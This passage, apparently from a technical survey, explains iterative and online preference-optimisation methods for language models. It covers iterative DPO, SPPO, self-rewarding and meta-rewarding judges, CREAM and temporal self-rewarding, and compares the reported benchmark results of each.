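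The argument for fresh answers is that training moves the policy away from the answers in its pairs, sometimes a long way. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 RLHF run at Anthropic in which the trained policy gave answers, on average, more than e²⁵ times the probability the starting model did.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, makes a cleaner comparison. Both runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used that model's own answers and ranked them with the same 8B reward model, Athene-RM. Offline DPO raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 27.3 to 53.2, and DPO with new answers at every step raised it to 83.1. With a score that high, the 8B model has probably learned some of what automatic judges like, as well as how to answer better. It is less doubtful that generating new answers during training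 helps. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO in win rate against the SFT model, though it proposes an offline method because repeated generation and annotation take so many resources.

The choice of reward model can matter as much as the choice to iterate. When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, which is larger but worse at judging reasoning, three rounds of training produced a model with a length-controlled win rate of only 20.7. This was lower than their offline DPO model's win rate, though its Arena-Hard score of 24.3 was slightly higher. Training loss was lower with UltraRM, which suggests that its preferences were easier to learn, so a developer who compared only the losses would have chosen the worse reward model.

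### Answer checkers

For mathematics and other questions with a known answer, a program that checks answers can replace the reward model. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Llama 2 70B Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions with reasoning for each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems, and the program compared only the final number with the known answer. Each pair had a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer, with up to ten pairs per problem and 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The pool of correct solutions also included the dataset's human-written one, so that a problem the model never solved could still produce a pair.

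To the DPO loss they add a likelihood term, which is the SFT loss on the chosen answer averaged over its tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |y_w| is the length of the chosen answer in tokens, and α is the weight of the term, set to 1 in all reported runs. Each round started from Mt and also used it as the reference, with β = 0.1 on GSM8K.

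| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| M1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| M2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| M3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| M4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |
| One round, DPO term only | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| One round, likelihood term only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |

ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH contains competition problems. On all three tests, more than half of the total gain came in the first round. The last gain on GSM8K was half a point, which is smaller than that test's sampling error of about one point.

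Both parts of the loss contributed. With DPO alone, the probability of the correct solutions fell on GSM8K, as in case B of the worked example in the first section. With imitation alone, the probability of both correct and incorrect solutions rose, because they resemble each other. The combined loss raised the probability of the correct solutions and lowered that of the incorrect ones.

However, Lanchantin and colleagues added a similar term to their mathematics runs on Llama 3.1 8B and saw no benefit. They point out that the probability of their chosen answers didn't fall much without it. Their answers were also much fresher than Pang and colleagues', which may be why. It makes sense to log the probability of the chosen answers from the start and add the term if that probability drops.

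The supply of pairs shrinks as the model improves, since a problem that the model always solves has no rejected answer. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in later rounds to try to get enough wrong answers. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (2025), Tu, Lin and colleagues ran six rounds with an answer checker and also raised the temperature once the gains flattened. They got little improvement from Llama 3.1 8B. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, gained about 11 points on a 500-problem subset of MATH with the Instruct version of that model, so the training recipe may matter as much as the model.

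A checker that looks only at the final answer can also reward bad reasoning. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and the response containing it can then be labeled as chosen despite its flawed reasoning. Pang and colleagues' ARC scores still rose, presumably because sound reasoning leads to the right option more often than guessing does.

The choice of pair seems to matter less here than with a reward model, where scores rank the answers from best to worst. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct solution with every incorrect one and averaged the losses, but found no substantial difference from using one random pair per problem.

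A single run can use both kinds of judge. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on a mix of mathematics problems, scored by a checker, and chat prompts, scored by the reward model. It scored 57.3 on the MATH subset, compared with 58.7 for the model trained with the checker alone. On Arena-Hard, it scored 57.1, compared with 50.4 for the model trained with the reward model alone. They suggest that the chat benchmarks contain enough mathematics and coding questions for a checker's signal to improve scores.

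### Pairwise judges and SPPO

A reward model scores each answer separately. A pairwise judge compares two answers and estimates the probability that the first is better, so it can capture circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score can represent. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, a method built around such a judge.

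The method treats training as a game between two policies, each trying to write answers that the judge prefers to the other's. At the equilibrium of the game, no other policy would win more than half of its comparisons with the model. To approach it, SPPO needs to know how often an answer y beats the previous model's answers. Write this win rate as P(y ≻ π_t), the judge's probability of preferring y, averaged over answers drawn from Mt. A classic algorithm for such games then updates the policy by

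$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_t)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This is the RLHF solution again, with Mt as the reference and the win rate as the reward. (Wu and colleagues write η for 1/β.) Taking logarithms gives a target for each answer:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

DPO gets rid of Z(x) by subtracting one answer from another. SPPO instead replaces log Z(x) with the constant 1/(2β) and fits each answer to its own target by squared error:

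$$L_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \frac1\beta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac12\right)\right]^2$$

An answer's probability should rise if it wins more than half of its comparisons, fall if it wins less than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half. The hat marks an estimate from samples. Suppose Mt writes five answers, and the judge gives the first a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of beating the other four. If we count its comparison with itself as a tie, its estimated win rate is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. This is 0.2 above one half, so its log-probability should rise by 0.2/β.

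As in SPACE, the loss treats each answer separately, so it penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. For a single pair whose winner is certain, the two squared errors are the same as those in SPIF with c = 2, apart from a constant factor. The methods then differ in where the chosen answer comes from and in SPIF's extra term.

The experiments used β = 0.001, so the first answer in the example should gain 200 in log-probability. That is impossible if Mt gives it a log-probability of −150, since a probability can't exceed one. The target is so large because a constant replaces log Z(x). The constant is accurate when β is large, but at 0.001, estimating log Z(x) from the same five answers instead would give the best one a target of only log 5, or about 1.6. In practice, training takes small steps towards targets it will never reach, and pushes each answer's probability up or down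 roughly in proportion to how far its win rate is from one half. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning, use a reward in a similar way, and Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a semi-online variant of such a method. Their convergence theorem covers the average of the policies from all rounds, not the last checkpoint.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct for three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts and five answers per prompt. Their judge, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. They trained on the best and worst of the five answers and used all five to estimate the win rates. They also ran iterative DPO and IPO, a variant that trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as a held-out judge.

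| Model | SPPO | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 17.11 | 17.11 | 17.11 |
| M1 | 24.79 | 23.81 | 23.78 |
| M2 | 26.89 | 24.23 | 21.08 |
| M3 | 28.53 | 22.30 | 20.06 |

After one round, models trained with the three losses scored within about a point of each other, but only SPPO kept improving. It raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 22.92 to 38.77 over three rounds.

SPPO's final six-point lead over DPO probably overstates its advantage. The company Snorkel had already released a model trained from the same Mistral checkpoint with three rounds of iterative DPO, using the same judge and the same split of the prompts. Wu and colleagues measured that model at 26.39, four points above their own DPO run and two below SPPO. However, its answers were longer than SPPO's, at 2,736 characters compared with 2,163.

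A small judge can improve a model many times its size, since comparing answers is easier than writing them. The judge can also help without training the model. Wu and colleagues had PairRM pick the best of 16 answers from the Mistral model before any SPPO training, which raised its win rate to 22.45%. After one round of SPPO, the model had a higher win rate than that with a single answer.

The number of possible pairwise comparisons grows faster than the number of answers. A reward model scores eight answers in eight calls, but eight answers form 28 pairs. A developer who needs only the best and the worst can use a knock-out tournament of ten comparisons, with four in the first stage, three more among the winners and three among the losers. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) lists a related method, INPO, as using ten comparisons and 20 judge calls for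 eight answers. It lists another method, XPO, as generating 16 answers per prompt. Two methods run on the same prompts for the same number of rounds can therefore require quite different amounts of computation.

### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) starts from the same game (a Nash equilibrium is the point where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone). It differs from SPPO in how it deals with Z(x). Subtracting the update for one answer from the update for another leaves

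$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)}{\beta}$$

and the method fits the left-hand side to the right with a cross-entropy loss, which measures the mismatch between predicted and actual probabilities. Like DPO, it controls only the difference between two answers.

According to Wu and colleagues, the version that Rosset and colleagues ran is iterative DPO with the ordinary DPO loss, not the game-theoretic one. GPT-4 scores the answers, and the training data includes GPT-4's own answers as well as the model's. Wu and colleagues are describing a competing method, but if they are right, the published results can't show whether the game-theoretic loss helps. Those results would mainly reflect what a 7B model gains from having a much stronger model as both teacher and judge. SPPO's results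 don't have this problem, since its only outside help was a small judge.

### How often to regenerate the answers

The methods described so far freeze a checkpoint for a whole round. In 2024, Guo and colleagues moved to online training with online AI feedback (OAIF). According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model writes two answers at each training step and another language model picks the better one. The model can then train on the pair using the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. Human labellers could hardly keep up with this loop, so the method depends on an automatic judge. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) argues that researchers designed these losses for fixed datasets and never adapted them properly to online training.

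Lanchantin and colleagues tested the whole range from online to offline DPO by varying s, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Online DPO has s = 1, and they call everything between that and offline DPO semi-online. They compared these with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and raises or lowers the answer's probability accordingly.

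They trained separate models for mathematics, using an answer checker, and for chat, using the Athene reward model. MATH500 is the 500-problem subset of MATH. The NuminaMath test has 1,980 problems held back from the training source.

| Method | Steps between refreshes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
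| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, all the methods that refreshed the answers beat offline DPO by about two to five points, and the differences among them were within the margin of error or close to it. Answers up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. At 64 prompts per step, 100 steps means one refresh per 6,400 prompts. The rounds in *RLHF Workflow* and the SPPO experiments used 20,000 prompts each, about three times as many, so freezing the checkpoint for that long may not have hurt the results much.

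With the chat settings, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use. Refreshing every 10 steps scored seven points lower on Arena-Hard than refreshing after every step, a gap larger than the reported uncertainty. On AlpacaEval 2 the two were almost level, at 81.6 and 83.1 respectively. GRPO scored 75.2 there, the lowest of the methods with fresh answers, but came first on Arena-Hard. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online DPO perform similarly, which holds better for mathematics than for chat. The error margins in both cases come from sampling and judging answers, not from repeated training runs, so small differences between methods could also be due to chance.

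These results partly answer the objection that DPO-type losses are badly suited to online training, since online DPO did not fall behind GRPO in mathematics. However, DPO runs often diverged suddenly. This happened less often with a larger epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny. The mathematics runs used an epsilon of 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ for the chat runs.

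The main practical advantage of a longer interval is that answer generation and training can run in parallel. The training machines must wait for new answers at every step when s = 1, but with s = 100 the generating machines can work through 100 batches at once. This matters more for large models, whose answers take longer to produce.

### Fresh answers, new prompts or more training

Training for several rounds usually gives the model more preference pairs and more training steps than a single offline stage, and often new prompts too. A better score after three rounds therefore doesn't by itself show that the newly generated answers helped.

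The chat experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues rules out new prompts and a newer reference as explanations for the gap between offline and online DPO, because every run used the same 1,000 prompts and kept the starting model as a fixed reference. (In mathematics, the runs with fresh answers also refreshed the reference, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers.) The chat runs trained for up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or about 48 passes over the prompts. Only the online model saw new answers on each pass, so repetition may have hurt the offline model as much as staleness did, although selecting the best checkpoint on held-out prompts would have limited the damage.

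Pang and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of more pairs from that of a second round. They doubled the number of pairs in the first round, with all answers still coming from M0, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.1 to 74.8. Two ordinary rounds, which use the same total number of pairs, reached 78.0. The remaining 3.2 points, about twice the sampling error of the difference, come from the second round's new answers, reference and starting weights together. The difference also depends on how long the doubled run trained. Each ordinary round was limited to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. If the same limit applied to the doubled run, it could not have finished one pass over its roughly 115,000 pairs, while the two ordinary rounds had up to 10,000 steps in total.

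Theory and other experiments support the same conclusion. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) argues that DPO is especially sensitive to training answers unlike those the model writes, and confirms on a real preference dataset that narrowing the gap between the training answers and the model's own improves the result. In the SPIN experiment on Zephyr, training for extra epochs on the first round's pairs never did as well as running a second round.

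New prompts seem to be optional at first. Pang and colleagues used the same problems in every round and still gained 26 points on GSM8K. New prompts become more useful once the model has solved most of the old ones, because solved problems no longer produce preference pairs. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes both approaches. The researchers used about 160,000 of the 790,000 mathematics problems in one set per round, partly because training on the full set at once made it harder to keep the policy from drifting. They reused all the problems in a smaller set of 300,000 each round until scores stopped improving.

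Fresh answers and new prompts don't guarantee progress, either. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, iterative DPO had both in every round, but its win rate rose by less than half a point in the second round and fell by two points in the third. The judge, the loss and the training settings can each keep another round from improving the model.

### Iterative DPO and reinforcement learning

If DPO with old answers can match GRPO, a developer might save a good deal of computation. Tu and colleagues report that after six rounds of DPO with a checker, a model matched published models trained with reinforcement learning while using much less computation. But they took the other models' results and GPU times as published and did not run both methods with the same amount of computation. Differences in training data and software could account for part of the saving.

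Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO and GRPO on the same model and data. GRPO worked best with eight answers per prompt, scoring 58.1 on MATH500 against 55.7 with four and 57.6 with twelve. It trains on all of the answers, while DPO trains on two, so a DPO step takes less memory. The two methods performed about equally well, but the comparison didn't hold total compute fixed, so it doesn't show how much compute DPO saves.

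The results in *Is it RL or Data?* (October 2026) look less favourable to training in rounds. The paper compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. After one round of fine-tuning, the model was 10.9 percentage points behind GRPO. Three rounds, each using answers from the latest checkpoint, closed about 30% of that gap, or 3.2 points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 6.2 points). On test problems unlike the training data, the extra rounds gave almost no improvement.

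The result doesn't directly apply to iterative DPO, because rejection-sampling fine-tuning learns nothing from incorrect answers. In Pang and colleagues' first round, adding incorrect answers to the loss raised GSM8K accuracy from 65.2% to 73.1%, so DPO might have closed more of the gap. GRPO also refreshed its answers 300 times instead of three, sampled more answers and used a larger learning rate. If Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics results hold here too, the frequent refreshes were not GRPO's main advantage. Settling the question would require running iterative DPO and GRPO on the same prompts, with the same number of sampled answers and the same total GPU time.

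## Letting the model rank its own answers

An outside judge requires labels or money, and a fixed one does not improve along with the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy itself as the judge. They hoped that as the model got better at following instructions, it would also get better at grading, since grading an answer is itself an instruction to follow. Each round is the same as in iterative DPO except for the scoring. Mt writes four answers to each prompt, then uses a grading prompt to grade each answer three times, each time writing a short justification and a score out of 5. The average of the three scores is the answer's final score, and the best and worst answers form the pair. After training, Mt+1 both writes and grades the next round's answers.

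### Making the model a usable judge

The grading prompt tells the model to add up points for each answer. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for dealing usefully with the question's basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for being expert, suited to the question and free of anything superfluous. With this prompt, a model that had never been trained on judging ordered 65.1% of answer pairs as people had, compared with 26.6% when the prompt instead described five quality levels to choose from. Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so many of the scores given with the second prompt were probably ties.

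Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 70B base model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant and 1,630 examples of judging. Volunteers had ranked the Open Assistant answers without explaining their rankings, so a fine-tuned model wrote justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers in the same order as the volunteers. They also discarded some of the examples scored four, because the model gave that score so often. The judging examples raised the model's agreement with the human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% and left the quality of its answers about the same.

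The loop used human preferences through those 1,630 examples. Later, an outside model, Claude 2, compared checkpoints every 200 steps to decide when each round should stop.

Yuan and colleagues count the supervised stage as iteration 1, so their "three iterations" contain only two rounds of preference training. In the table, M0 is the fine-tuned model.

| Model | New pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Answer length | Agreement with people | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
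|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | – | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 | 6.78 | 60.3 |
| M1 | 3,964 | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 | 7.01 | 59.3 |
| M2 | 6,942 | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 | 7.25 | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled, but it isn't adjusted for length, and the answers more than doubled in length. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, though people can favour long answers too. The improvement in judging is less certain. It was three points over both rounds, and the sampling error was nearly two points because the test set had only 541 scored answers. Most of the model's judging ability came from the seed data.

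Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

### Training the judge too

Self-rewarding trains the model to write answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

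The experiment started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times, for a total of 385,000 judgements per round. For each prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most. The meta-judge then compared the judgements of that answer in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers computed Elo ratings, as used in chess, from the results and paired the highest- and lowest-rated judgements as preference data for training the judge. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

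The table compares this with ordinary self-rewarding. In at least some rounds, both loops favoured shorter answers when scores were close. The win rates are length-controlled, and agreement is measured against human rankings of Open Assistant answers.

| Model | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement, self-rewarding | Agreement, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
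| M1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| M2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| M3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| M4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

Meta-rewarding finished four points ahead in win rate, about twice the sampling error of the difference, though each method was run only once. On Arena-Hard it led by 1.8 points, and each score had a margin of error of about two points. SPPO had reached a 38.8% win rate from the same Llama model using a small outside judge.

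It is harder to show that the judge improved. Its agreement with people peaked in round 2, then fell back to where it had started. The researchers attribute this to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human ones in the test. They also had GPT-4 check the model's choices of its best and worst answers out of seven. By round 4, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the meta-rewarding model's choices and 64.4% of those made by the self-rewarding model, which had no meta-judge training. The meta-rewarding model had been ahead in the first three rounds, so training the judge may have made it improve sooner without making it better in the end.

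The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, how often it chose the judgement shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these choices made the judge give higher scores, raising its average from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With so many scores near the maximum, the judge had less room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

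### How a wrong ranking feeds the next round

Suppose Mt gives its highest score to a confident answer that is false. DPO then makes Mt+1 more likely to write such answers. Mt+1 also does the grading, with weights that have just been trained to favour the false answer. An outside judge might make the same mistake in every round, but training the policy would not reinforce the mistake in the judge.

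In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Wang and colleagues who reran SPIN) studied a version in which the feedback is explicit. They used the small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which they found too weak to grade answers from a prompt because scores on their tests fell after the first round. They instead ranked answers by log(π_t/π_0), the reward that DPO implies. Training raises this quantity for the chosen answer and lowers it for the rejected one, so a mistake in one round directly raises the wrong answer's ranking in the next.

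Their remedy is to have the previous checkpoint rank the same answers. Let C be the share of answer pairs that both checkpoints put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. With five answers there are ten pairs, and if the checkpoints agree on eight of them, C is 0.8. The loss then mixes each preference pair with its reverse:

$$L = C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

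Ordinary DPO keeps widening the margin between the two implied rewards. This loss is lowest when σ of the margin equals C, so at C = 0.9 training stops widening the margin once it reaches 2.2. At C = 0.5 the target margin is 0, so the model learns no preference from the pair.

The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. Wang, He and colleagues call the fine-tuned model M1, but it is M0 here.

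| Model | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| M1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| M2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| M3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| M4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| M5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

The plain loop peaked after one round and then lost more than 12 points, while CREAM peaked after three rounds and lost only one point. On Llama 2, the weaker model, two plain rounds lowered the average from 49.4 to 40.1, but CREAM raised it to 50.5. A reward model that also had the correct answers raised it to 59.4. CREAM's check therefore prevented damage to Llama 2 but produced little of the gain that a good judge would have.

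The explanation is uncertain for two reasons. Each round has a single value of C, so CREAM softens a clear preference as much as a doubtful one. A hand-picked value should therefore work nearly as well, but the best one the researchers tried reached only 81.3 after two rounds, and some of the gap with CREAM may be chance. Two tables also give different values of C for CREAM's first comparison between checkpoints, 0.73 and 0.39. If training used 0.39, the reversed pairs outweighed the originals, and the first round trained the model to prefer the answers it had ranked last.

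Checkpoints can also agree on wrong rankings. CREAM's C reached 0.92 in the second comparison, yet its rankings were correct at most 70% of the time on labelled pairs. The two checkpoints must therefore share most of their mistakes, which is unsurprising because a checkpoint and its immediate successor have nearly the same weights. Measuring consistency against the outside reward model instead raised Llama 2's first-round average from 48.8 to 50.2 but hardly changed Llama 3's.

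### Self-judge or outside judge

In their work on temporal self-rewarding, Wang and colleagues swapped the judge and kept the rest of the loop. The self-judge was Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 1,871 judging examples in which GPT-4o's scores matched the dataset's original order. The outside judges were two versions of AutoJ, an open model built for evaluation, with 6 and 13 billion parameters. These are the scores after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding:

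| Judge | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.7 | 19.9 | 8.8 | 5.66 |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.4 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 5.45 |
| AutoJ-13B | 28.9 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 5.58 |

The larger judge did much better on the plain win rate and on Arena-Hard, and Wang and colleagues conclude that self-judging may have no advantage over a stronger judge. But the 13B judge's lead disappears once the win rate accounts for length, and the Arena-Hard score isn't adjusted for length, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. Their temporal variant takes rejected answers from the starting model to keep the contrast within pairs from shrinking. With this variant, self-judging had the highest length-controlled win rate of the three, at 27.9 against 19.9 for the 13B judge.

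A larger judge can do worse than the model itself. In the meta-rewarding experiment, the model started with a length-controlled win rate of 25.5%. After one round, this rose to 27.9% when the model judged its own answers, but fell to 24.6% when the judge was Starling-RM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured longer answers.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found that four judges favoured answers from their own model or model family by an average of 6.8 to 11.3 points more than unrelated judges did. This bias largely cancels in an ordinary self-rewarding loop, because both answers in a pair come from the same checkpoint. It becomes a problem when a developer mixes in answers from another model, or measures progress with a judge from the same family as the policy.

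### New information or sharper habits

A model that grades its own answers receives no new information from outside. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still improve because it may recognise a good answer more easily than it produces one. Training on its own grades then makes good answers easier to produce, a process they call sharpening.

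The simplest case uses the model's log-probability as the reward. Putting this into the RLHF solution with Mt as the reference gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model gives one of two answers 60% of the time, that share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. Accuracy rises with it if that answer is correct but falls from 40% to 4% if it is wrong, and the reward is equally high either way. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves its guarantees for a loop with this reward, which is very different from a grading prompt with a five-point rubric.

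The model's preferences often favor better answers. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers to each problem and scores them, and the gap is the accuracy of the answers it would keep minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 60% of all answers are correct and 66% of the kept ones are, the gap is six points. With nearly every scoring method, the smallest models and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap on mathematics. This is consistent with Llama 2's collapse in the CREAM experiment, although that experiment used a different ranking method. The gap grows as the judging model becomes more capable and shrinks as the answering model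 does, which is a reason to prefer a stronger outside judge. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds in both large and small models.

Studies from 2026 have looked at what happens after that, using reinforcement learning with rewards such as the model's confidence or its agreement with its own majority answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training eventually collapses regardless of the settings. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how the self-assessed reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, until in the extreme the model gives the same answer to every problem. However, models that were confident at the start never collapsed in its experiments, which also linked the risk to the number of training problems. In both studies, the model's own reward did not indicate that collapse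 was coming. Neither study used DPO with a grading prompt, so their thresholds may not carry over.

### Checking the judge before each round

Before every round, developers can test the model's judgment by measuring how often its rankings agree with trusted labels. The current checkpoint generates several answers to each prompt and ranks them, and developers take a few hundred of the best-and-worst pairs it would train on. People or an answer checker then label those pairs without seeing the model's scores. A tie counts as half an agreement. With 400 pairs and agreement around 65%, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a drop of one or two points between rounds could easily be noise.

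The pairs need to be fresh because the model's agreement with other judges on old answers can change differently from its agreement on new ones. In the last two meta-rewarding rounds, its agreement with people on the human-written answers fell, while its agreement with GPT-4 on its own pairs rose. A second set of pairs, kept the same in every round, makes the rounds comparable.

The same labels can show whether to use an outside judge. The better choice is whichever candidate judge agrees with the labels more often, provided it doesn't simply pick the longer answer. Song and colleagues suggest also using a small labelled set to tune how much weight training gives the judge's scores, or even to reverse the scores if they favor worse answers.

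If no judge's agreement is clearly above 50%, more rounds will not help, and further labels are better used to train the judge. Yuan and colleagues' 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, compared with three points from two rounds of self-training.

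## Choosing which checkpoint supplies the rejected answers

In most of the loops described so far, the latest checkpoint Mt generates the rejected answers. This keeps them close to what the model currently produces, but as the model improves, the rejected answers improve too and become harder to distinguish from the chosen ones. The rejected answers could instead come from the starting model M0, a replay buffer that mixes old and new answers, or a separate, weaker model.

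### Vanishing contrast

The DPO gradient contains the difference ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x). If the two answers are alike, these gradients point in nearly the same direction and mostly cancel.

Suppose a toy policy represents each answer by two numbers, its count of correct steps and its count of useful examples, and assigns it a log-probability of θ₁ × steps + θ₂ × examples, minus a normalising constant. The constant cancels when the two answers' gradients are subtracted, which leaves the difference between their counts. With β = 0.1 and the starting weight of 0.5, the gradient is 0.05 times that difference.

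| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early round | (6, 3) | (2, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.25 |
| Later round | (8, 5) | (7, 5) | (1, 0) | 0.05 |

The later pair gives a gradient one fifth as large and teaches nothing about examples, since both answers have five.

Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in their self-rewarding run on Llama 3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from each round, and the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar. They prove that the difference between the two answers' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their representations, and conclude that training collapses as this distance approaches zero.

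Their run didn't collapse, however, and its length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 13.3 after the first to 19.9 after the fourth. A smaller gradient also matters less than the theorem implies, because optimisers such as Adam scale their steps relative to the size of recent gradients. The greater danger is that the useful part of the gradient shrinks while the noise from wrongly ranked pairs does not.

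The score gap could have shrunk for reasons other than the answers becoming more similar. The model chose the pairs and GPT-4o-mini scored them, so the gap would fall if the model became worse at judging. It would also fall if most answers approached the top of the five-point scale. Using rejected answers from an older checkpoint would widen the measured gap in all of these cases, but a better judge or a finer scale might fix the problem more directly.

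### Temporal self-rewarding

Wang and colleagues' remedy takes rejected answers from the past and chosen answers from a preview of the next model. One round has four steps:

1. Mt and M0 each write seven answers to every prompt, and Mt scores all 14.
2. Mt's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one, whichever model wrote it.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If Mt scores the best of these above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
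4. Training starts again from Mt, on the revised pairs, and produces Mt+1.

Each full round therefore needs two DPO runs, and Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested the old rejected answers without the temporary model. All scores below are for Llama 3.1-8B.

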